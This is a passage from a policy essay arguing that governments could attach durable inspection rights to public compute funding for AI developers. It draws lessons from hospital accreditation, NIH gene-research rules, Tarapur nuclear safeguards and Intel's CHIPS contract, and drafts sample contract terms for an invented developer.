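A hospital can choose between a state inspection agency and a private accreditor that Medicare has approved. In the 2021 fiscal year, private accreditors covered 3,503 of 4,272 participating hospitals, or 82%, according to the *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. An accreditor can approve a hospital for up to three years and must inspect it again, unannounced, before the approval expires. Its inspectors watch staff treat patients, read medical and administrative records, and check the building against fire-safety rules.

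If inspectors find a serious failure, Medicare usually gives the hospital 90 days to correct it, or 23 days if patients are in immediate danger. Nearly every hospital corrects the problem. The best-known exception is King-Harbor, a public hospital in a poor part of Los Angeles, which failed its last inspection in August 2007 after years of warnings. It lost about $200 million a year in federal money and closed its emergency room almost at once. Medicare showed that it was prepared to cut off a hospital's funding, but doing so left the neighbourhood without its main hospital for years, which is a good reason for officials to avoid doing it again.

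### The trouble with delegated inspection

The accreditors collect fees from the hospitals they inspect. Many also sell consulting services, so the same organisation may advise a hospital on how to pass and then decide whether it has passed. The National Center for Health Research argued that this undermines the integrity of the inspections.

CMS checks the accreditors by sending state inspectors to a sample of hospitals within 60 days of an accreditor's visit. The "disparity rate" is the share of these checks in which the state found a serious deficiency that the accreditor had missed. NCHR cited rates of 46% for hospitals and 57% for psychiatric hospitals.

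The problem is less serious than these figures suggest. Many of the missed deficiencies concern the building, such as its fire protection, according to PSQH's *2020 Report to Congress*, an article in a trade magazine on patient safety. A hospital can also change between two visits up to 60 days apart, and some of the samples were very small. Even so, an inspector that misses serious problems in almost half of the checks gives the government little assurance.

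In February 2024 CMS (2024) proposed to limit paid consulting by accreditors, ban their staff from inspecting places where they had a financial interest, and change how it calculates the disparity rate. The proposed rule, in the Federal Register (2024), would also have required accreditors to give CMS their inspection findings. It is odd that the agency still had to propose this after depending on private inspectors for decades.

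A recurring benefit keeps the recipient willing to admit inspectors, but the pandemic showed that it does not ensure inspections take place. CMS suspended the state check visits in March 2020, and they had not resumed by the end of the 2021 fiscal year. By then the accreditors were also behind on 602 hospital surveys, but the hospitals still received their payments.

A frontier developer is much less dependent on the state than a hospital. To supply a quarter of OpenAI's revenue, the US government would have to spend about $12.5 billion a year with the company. A developer can also move some of its computing abroad, which a hospital can't do with its patients. The accreditation system more closely resembles the audits that Brundage and colleagues want governments to require from AI suppliers, and it shows what can go wrong when the inspected company pays the inspector.

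### One grant that binds a whole university

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued its first guidelines on genetic engineering in 1976, when scientists feared that altered microbes might escape from a laboratory. As a condition of funding, an institution that receives any NIH support for research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material must follow the guidelines in all such research there, whoever funds it.

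For example, if a university had one $300,000 NIH grant for gene research, it would also have to apply the NIH guidelines to a $10 million project that a drug company paid for on the same campus. An inspection clause for AI could similarly require a developer that took public money for one data centre to open its testing records for every model. The courts' treatment of conditions that reach beyond the funded project suggests that such a clause would be easier to defend if Congress wrote it.

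Most of the checking is local. Each institution sets up a biosafety committee of at least five people, at least two of whom have no other connection with the institution. The committee reviews the riskier experiments, and the institution must report serious accidents and violations to NIH, normally within 30 days. NIH may suspend or end funding for a project that breaks the rules, and for other genetic research at the same institution. It can also require the institution to get NIH approval in advance for every such project.

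In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, evaded review by trying an early gene therapy on patients in Israel and Italy without his university's permission. He lost research grants and had to resign as head of his department. The sanction worked because his academic career depended on grants and his university had strong reason to distance itself from him.

A company that takes no NIH money can ignore the guidelines unless a contract or another law makes them binding. NIH only encourages such companies to comply. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 to cover private laboratories but passed none. Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance in 1977 that covered companies as well as universities. The industry still came to the city, and Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, opened a laboratory there a few years later.

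A rule that binds only funding recipients leaves a larger gap in AI than it did in biology. In 1976 universities did most genetic engineering, so a rule attached to grants covered most of the field, and its coverage shrank only as industry grew. Private companies already build nearly all frontier AI models.

### What the 2025 order added

A 2022 dispute showed why it matters whether a funding condition applies to a project or to the whole institution. Boston University researchers had combined parts of two strains of the coronavirus. The university's biosafety committee had approved the work, as the guidelines required. But NIH asked why the university had not told it beforehand, since a separate policy called for extra federal review of some dangerous government-funded research. The university answered that it had paid for the experiment itself and did not have to tell NIH.

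On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an order on "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a germ more harmful or infectious in ways that could threaten the public. The order required agencies to put new terms into every life-science grant and contract. A breach can lead to the immediate loss of current federal funding and up to five years without federal life-science grants. The institution may be held responsible for a breach by one of its scientists.

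Under the order, recipients must agree that compliance is "material", a term from the False Claims Act, to the government's decision to pay them. If a recipient knowingly makes a false claim, that law lets the government sue for three times what it lost, plus penalties. The order itself sets no sum to repay, but a university that hid a banned experiment might have to pay far more than the grant that funded it.

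This threat is much stronger than the old one because it includes money the university has not yet applied for. A university with hundreds of NIH-funded scientists could not go five years without new grants. The same penalty would barely affect a company that had never wanted a grant.

The order gave the White House science office 180 days to produce a strategy for limiting and tracking dangerous research done without federal money, and asked for a legislative proposal if the government lacked the necessary powers. With that request, the government fairly plainly admitted that grant conditions alone are not enough.

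### Tarapur after the American fuel stopped

In 1963 the United States agreed to help India build a nuclear power station at Tarapur, north of Mumbai. General Electric supplied two reactors, and the US government lent India about $80 million on easy terms. It also promised to sell India enriched uranium fuel for 30 years. India promised to use the plant only for peaceful purposes and to accept "safeguards", which are inspections to check that no nuclear material has gone missing. The station opened in 1969, and in 1971 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took over the inspections under an agreement with both countries.

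In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS, a reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s and that used American heavy water. India had promised to use CIRUS peacefully, but nobody had the right to inspect it, and India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Canada cut off its nuclear help, but that gave it no way to get inspectors into CIRUS.

Congress reacted with a 1978 law that, after a grace period, barred nuclear exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear sites to inspection. India refused. President Carter approved one more fuel shipment to India in 1980, and the Senate let it through by 48 votes to 46.

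When the United States threatened to stop supplying fuel, Indian officials argued that if it broke its promise to deliver, India would no longer have to honour the safeguards at Tarapur or ask permission before extracting plutonium from the used fuel. Washington insisted that these obligations would continue. Carter had defended the 1980 shipment partly because the United States might lose its existing inspections if it refused.

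In 1982 the United States and India agreed that France would sell the fuel instead and India would continue to accept inspections. The IAEA went on visiting Tarapur for the remaining 11 years of the agreement, although the United States was supplying nothing.

The agreement expired in October 1993, and India could have claimed that the inspections had expired with it. Instead, India signed a new agreement with the IAEA, which took effect in March 1994. China, and later Russia, then delivered fuel for the plant. India eventually brought both reactors under the wider inspection agreement it made with the IAEA in 2009. The inspections have outlasted American deliveries by about four decades.

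India still disliked inspections, but its Tarapur reactors needed more enriched uranium than it could produce. Every country willing to sell it required safeguards, and when India replaced one supplier, the next imposed the same condition. India experimented with a substitute fuel made with its own plutonium, but still bought foreign uranium.

The inspections did not extend beyond Tarapur, though. India built reactors of its own design and could keep foreign inspectors out of them because they used no imported fuel or equipment. A developer could similarly give inspectors full access to a subsidised data centre and do its most sensitive work elsewhere.

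Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to enriched uranium, but a data centre can keep running without new ones, unlike a reactor that runs out of fuel. IAEA inspectors can also count fuel rods, seal containers and leave cameras running, and they know roughly how much uranium should be there. An AI developer can copy a model's weights to another building without changing what an inspector would find in the first. As a state, India also had a foreign policy to protect, so it stood to lose more than the fuel by breaking the agreement.

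### Which conditions lasted?

| Recipient | Benefit | Main condition | Way out | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large US banks | Up to $45 billion each in government capital | Limits on pay, and access to the books | Repay the government | 8 to 14 months for most of the largest |
| US hospitals | Payments for about a quarter of hospital care | Safety standards and unannounced inspection | Stop treating Medicare patients for payment | About 60 years so far |
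| Universities with NIH grants | Research money, renewed by application | Safety rules for all genetic research on site | Give up NIH support for such research | 50 years so far |
| India, at Tarapur | Reactors, a loan and regular fuel | Inspection of the plant and its fuel | Find fuel that came without inspection | More than 50 years so far |

Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, and three of them are well known partly because they lasted. Most of the recipients that stayed also could not do without the money or the fuel. Only the bank case shows what happens when strong companies find another source of funds, and the banks are the closest match to Google, OpenAI or Anthropic.

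The size of the benefit does not explain the difference. Bank of America received more than 500 times as much as the Tarapur loan, in dollars of the day, and left the program in just over a year. The bank needed confidence during a panic, and once the panic had passed it wanted nothing else from the government. Hospitals and universities, by contrast, need new money every year, and Tarapur needed new fuel.

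The recipients' alternatives also mattered. The banks could raise money from private investors who did not care about executive pay. India could change suppliers but would still be subject to safeguards. Hospitals can find other privately insured patients, but seldom enough to replace a quarter of their income.

The funder also has to want the condition to last. Pay limits were a response to public anger, and few officials saw them as worth keeping for their own sake. The Treasury wanted its capital back in private hands, and the Federal Reserve gave way on the terms. American officials were much more stubborn about Tarapur, where the purpose of the condition was to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. They spent years finding another country to supply the fuel so that the inspections could continue.

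Today's public compute programmes support both developers that depend on the aid and developers that could do without it. A Korean start-up that needs another six months of chips is roughly like a university applying for its next grant, and could probably be persuaded to accept inspectors while the programme runs. A large American developer that accepts a one-off grant looks more like JPMorgan, which easily returned $25 billion in June 2009.

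A government can learn little, even from the arrangements that lasted, about how a developer would behave when inspection delays a product, because a hospital can go on treating patients while inspectors read its records, and Tarapur could generate electricity between visits.

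## How could an access condition be written to outlast the money?

A government can lose the access it paid for if the firm repays and leaves, if it stays and resists, or if officials give up the right, as Commerce did with Intel. A drafter can guard against all three, but nearly every safeguard makes the deal less attractive to the firm or to the officials who run the programme.

The drafter also has to pick the right kind of contract. *Access to records* (2024), the standard rule for federal grants in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets officials read records about an award, visit the site and talk to staff for as long as the recipient keeps the records. But it bars agencies from imposing "any other access requirements", which probably rules out a clause on model testing. Intel's contract was an "other transaction", a flexible agreement that most grant rules don't cover. A funder that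 wants broader inspection rights would need an "other transaction" too, or a statute that overrides the grant rule.

### When the firm repays and leaves

Intel's inspection duty would have survived repayment but probably not the end of the whole contract. One more line in the survival clause would have fixed that. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act (*International Activities* in the U.S. Code) has better wording. It requires a country that receives American nuclear material to accept safeguards for as long as it holds the material, "irrespective of the duration of other provisions in the agreement". The safeguards also cover any plutonium the country makes with the material.

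The AI equivalent would be a duty that follows a model trained on public compute, and any later model the developer builds from it. Repaying the money would not end that duty, though deleting the model would. But developers replace their models so quickly that the duty may have little left to cover after a few years. The contract also has to define "builds from", which is hard. Giving an old model further training clearly counts, but the link is weaker if the developer trains a new model from scratch on text that the old one wrote.

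Section 123 also requires countries without nuclear weapons to open all their peaceful nuclear activities to inspection as a condition of continued American supply. This wider duty lasts as long as the supplies do, unlike the permanent duty on supplied material. A compute programme could copy this arrangement by inspecting all of a developer's models while the developer uses the machines, and afterwards only the models produced on them.

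A company can also escape an access condition by moving the valuable part of its business into another company. Intel's contract bound its successors and barred it from transferring its obligations without Commerce's consent. If Intel had spun off the business that designs and sells its chips, the new company would have had to guarantee Intel's debts under the agreement until mid-2031 at the latest.

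Those terms suit a company whose value lies in factories, but an AI developer's model weights and staff can move without anyone buying the company. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection and paid to license its models, while Inflection carried on as a separate firm. An ordinary successor clause would not have bound Microsoft. The contract should therefore bar the developer from transferring a covered model's weights to anyone who has not accepted the same inspection terms.

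Investors will resist anything much broader. According to Crowell's *Final Rule from Commerce on National Security Guardrails for CHIPS Act Funding*, Commerce dropped a requirement that its controls apply to every affiliate under common control with the recipient. A developer's largest shareholder may be a cloud company that has its own models and would rather block the deal than open its laboratories to verifiers.

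Spreading the benefit over time gives the developer a reason to keep providing access, but a developer that needs 10,000 chips this spring gains little from a promise of 1,000 a year for ten years. The funder could instead provide the full benefit at once and ask for a letter of credit, under which a bank pays the funder on demand if the developer breaks the condition. At a fee of 1% a year, a $100 million letter would cost the developer $1 million a year. The funder would be more likely to collect because it would not have to sue first, though an official would still have to demand payment. A start-up short of cash might struggle to find a bank willing to issue the letter.

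### When the firm stays and resists

A developer that resists will usually do so by delaying. The contract should replace Intel's "reasonable notice" with fixed deadlines, such as entry within five working days and immediate preservation of logs, and count three missed deadlines in a year as a refusal. Otherwise a developer can be late every time without ever clearly breaking the contract. Some honest firms' mistakes will also count against them under this rule.

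An access condition also needs to account for the time it takes to get a court order. Intel's contract kept most disputes out of court for up to 180 days, but it allowed a lawsuit over the company's ownership after 45 days and did not pause Commerce's guardrail powers. An AI contract could treat entry as similarly urgent and exempt it from any waiting period, though a judge might still take weeks to order it.

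The funder can suspend computing time without going to court. Automatic suspension is better than leaving the decision to officials, because those who like the developer would be tempted to overlook a refusal of access. But a sudden cutoff could ruin a training run that has cost millions of dollars, quite possibly over a misunderstanding. Blocking new jobs while letting current ones finish would be a sensible compromise.

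Independent auditors can do much of the inspecting, provided the developer doesn't choose them. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a friendly auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry. They also want new ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Intel's contract included one such arrangement, requiring Intel to reimburse Commerce for the consultants who examined the company and its projects before signing. A funder could likewise hire the auditor and send the developer the bill. Qualified auditors are scarce, though, and some will have worked for the developer.

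The two sides should agree at signing how to handle trade secrets, instead of relying on an exemption like Intel's. They could list which material inspectors may copy and which they may only read on the premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only a few members of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise it for the rest. But inspectors who can't take copies will find a breach harder to prove later, so the developer should keep a sealed copy of whatever they read.

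The CHIPS Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, also protects companies from leaks by exempting information that Commerce collects under the programme from freedom-of-information requests and forbidding its publication, apart from a few uses such as court proceedings. An AI statute could copy this almost word for word, but the public would then learn little about what inspectors found. A short public statement of whether the developer passed would be a reasonable exception.

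### When the government gives the right away

A third party has to have a say in any amendment, because a clause that forbids amendments will not stop two parties who both want one. They can agree to amend that clause first.

Congress is the obvious body to write the condition, because it could make consent to inspection a statutory requirement for eligibility. To qualify for a CHIPS award, a company had to agree to supply the records Commerce needed to check the ban on expansion. Commerce and Intel could not bargain that requirement away, because it is in the statute. Congress could leave technical details, such as the kind of model access, to the contract, where officials can update them. An agency might still never use its right to inspect, so the statute should require a yearly count of inspections. The CHIPS Act already has GAO review the programme every two years for ten years.

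A weaker option is to require the agency to notify Congress before it changes anything. The CHIPS Act is inconsistent on this. One clause requires the Secretary to notify Congress before waiving the penalty for a late project, while another allows notice up to 15 days afterwards, when it is too late to object. Section 123 is much stricter. An ordinary nuclear agreement takes effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it within 60 days of session, but if the president exempts a country from one of the usual requirements, the agreement takes effect only if Congress passes a resolution in favour. Under the same rule, Commerce would have had to win a vote in Congress before releasing Intel from inspection. The rule would also delay harmless corrections, so it should cover only changes that reduce access.

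Another answer is to give the right to an independent body as well. One candidate is GAO, whose head serves a 15-year term and does not answer to the president. GAO could visit and read records, as Intel's contract allowed. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that GAO's head cannot carry out executive functions because Congress can remove him, so GAO probably could not enforce the right or veto an amendment. A non-profit trustee could do both if the contract named it as a party. It would need money, people with security clearances and a board that neither side could pack, and voters could not remove it if it performed badly.

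Shares can also carry a right to information if the government asks for one, though it did not at Intel. The government would then have access under two documents and would lose it only by giving up both. But investors' information rights in a private company usually end when it lists on a stock exchange, and they cover accounts and plans, not safety tests. A government that owns part of a developer also loses money when inspectors find a problem.

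### A model condition

Suppose a start-up called Larch gets two years of computing time on a public cluster, worth $100 million, and its last job ends in January 2029. The company and the figures are invented. Its contract might contain these terms:

1. Scope. Inspectors may see the records, computers, models and staff they need to check how Larch trained, tested and secured a covered model, or whether a model is covered. A covered model is one that Larch trained at least partly on the cluster, or later built from such a model's weights or mainly from its outputs. While Larch has computing time, every model it releases or uses internally is covered. Inspectors may not examine the political views of Larch, its staff or its models.
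2. Trigger. Inspectors may come once a year on a random date. They may also come when Larch plans to release a covered model, when it reports a serious incident, or when the head of the inspecting office gives written reasons to suspect a breach. Larch must preserve its logs as soon as it receives a request and admit inspectors within five working days.
3. Inspectors. The government's AI testing office sends its own staff and an auditor that it chooses and Larch pays for. They read the most sensitive material on Larch's premises. A neutral expert settles any dispute over a document within three days, and entry goes ahead in the meantime. If the office makes no visit for two years, the independent trustee may send the auditor itself.
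4. Duration. These terms last for ten years after Larch's last job on the cluster, even if Larch repays the money or either side ends the contract. Larch may give a covered model's weights only to someone who has accepted the same terms.
5. Remedy. If Larch refuses entry or misses three deadlines in a year, the cluster stops accepting its new jobs and the funder may reclaim the full $100 million. The funder or the trustee may also ask a judge to order entry immediately.
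6. Amendment. The funder may reduce access only after it has published the change with its reasons, given Congress 60 days' notice and obtained the trustee's written agreement.

The scope and the trigger burden an honest developer because they determine how many inspections it gets and how much staff time those take. The court order, the amendment rule and the duration of the survival clause add very little burden, as long as the developer trusts the government. A funder that has to make concessions should therefore narrow the scope before it weakens the remedies.

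### Five years after the last payment

On 6 February 2034 the testing office asks to see Larch's safety tests for a new model, which the company plans to release in March. Larch has not used the cluster for five years and now has annual revenue of $20 billion.

Larch can't argue that the duty ended with the money, because the fourth term runs until 2039. Its better argument is that the new model is not covered because Larch trained it from scratch on its own machines. The inspectors may check this, and by 13 February they should be reading the training logs. If the model started from random weights, and Larch did not train it mainly on an older covered model's outputs, the inspectors have to leave without seeing the safety tests. After five years the most likely outcome is that the access right is still valid but does not cover Larch's new model.

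A wider scope would fix this. For example, Larch could be required to open its most capable model to inspection for the full ten years, however that model was trained. Because courts are suspicious of conditions that reach beyond the funded project, Congress would have to write that term itself, and Larch would want much more than $100 million of computing time in return.

Suppose instead that the new model is covered and Larch refuses access. Larch has no jobs to stop, so that threat has no effect. If it expects even odds of having to repay the $100 million, refusing costs it $50 million. On the earlier assumption that a day's delay costs a tenth of daily revenue, a 30-day delay would cost $164 million, so even certain repayment would not deter it. At even odds of repayment, refusing is cheaper than accepting the delay unless Larch thinks a judge is at least 70% likely to order entry before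 the release.

The condition is therefore weak against a rich developer that expects the inspection to cause a month's delay. It is fairly strong when the inspection takes a week and runs alongside the developer's own tests, because Larch would then lose little by letting the inspectors in.

If the testing office has lost interest by 2034, the trustee can send the auditor after two years without a visit, and can go to court if Larch refuses. Intel's contract also let the head of GAO and the Commerce Department's inspector general visit, but only the department could enforce the contract.

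### Would the firms that matter sign?

Critics can fairly object that these terms will drive away the strongest developers. Google doesn't need a public cluster, and a company that can borrow privately may not want a trustee with access to its records.

The nuclear precedent is mildly encouraging. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance*, the United States had 26 nuclear cooperation agreements by January 2019, covering 49 countries as well as Taiwan and the International Atomic Energy Agency. So permanent safeguards did not deter most partners. But that figure leaves out the countries that stayed away, and many of those that signed wanted reactors or fuel that few others could sell them.

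The six companies in the White House accord have already promised some of this access by agreeing to hire outside auditors. A funding contract could make that promise binding and give officials the auditor's report, at little extra cost to a company that meant to keep its word. If a company refused even these terms, the government would learn something about how seriously it took the promise.

If the largest developers still refuse, the condition will cover only smaller ones. That is a real loss, but some of the smaller developers will grow, and a start-up that accepts a ten-year duty now may be a frontier developer by the time inspectors ask for access. The condition's scope would have to include the models the company is training by then.

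### Inspectors with a political purpose

Developers also have good reason to fear the government that employs the inspectors. The Trump administration demanded an audit of opinions at Harvard, and Judge Lin found that it had punished Anthropic for public criticism. An official with a right to enter a developer's offices could use it to delay a rival's release, search for embarrassing emails, or press the company to change how its model discusses an election.

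The model condition limits this in several ways. Random dates make it harder to single out a company, and written reasons give a judge something to examine. The ban on examining political views removes the easiest pretext. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors in an audit, which would stop an official from publishing a false finding without a response from the company.

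Disputes over access are hard to settle when a developer thinks an inspection is political from the start. If the developer can go to court before letting inspectors in, every guilty developer will make the same claim to delay inspection by weeks. But if it has to let them in first, officials can read whatever they like before a court can intervene. A reasonable compromise is to let inspectors in on time but seal any document the developer disputes until a judge has reviewed it.

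None of this would stop a government that is willing to ignore the courts. But such a government doesn't need a contract to pressure a developer, as the Anthropic dispute showed, so the clause adds fairly little to its power. The trustee also helps here, because it can publicly object when a hostile administration abuses access, as well as block a friendly one from giving it up.

### Why not simply pass a law?

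A universal legal duty would be simpler and, if Congress passed it, better. It would bind Google and Larch alike, nobody could escape it by repaying a grant, and no agency could trade it for shares. In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups made this case to Senate leaders in a letter published by ARI (2026), one of the signatories. The groups called the developers' voluntary commitments a step forward but said they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

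The three main bills in Congress would partly solve this problem. Hashim and colleagues report that two of them would leave the testing to independent verification organisations. The third, the SAFE AI Act, would be slow to start but would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a developer almost immediately. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which may improve the bills' chances, but the president would still have to sign one, or Congress would have to override his veto.

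A law would still have to say who may enter, how quickly, what they may copy and what happens when a company stalls. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing its frontier AI law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

The best argument for using a funding condition as a trial is that Congress could later write deadlines based on experience. A public cluster with five or six developers could show how many days an inspection takes, whether secrets leak and how often logs are inconsistent with a company's public statements. Developers would also have evidence to cite if inspections proved slower or less useful than officials had promised.

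Volunteers are a poor sample, since a company with something to hide will not apply. Temporary arrangements can also become permanent substitutes for legislation. The NIH's rules on genetic research, for example, are still only a funding condition after 50 years. To reduce that risk, the programme's statute could require a public report after two years, with a recommendation on whether to extend inspection to every frontier developer. The contracts' inspection terms could also end when a law gives the government at least the same access, so that early volunteers don't face two sets of inspectors.
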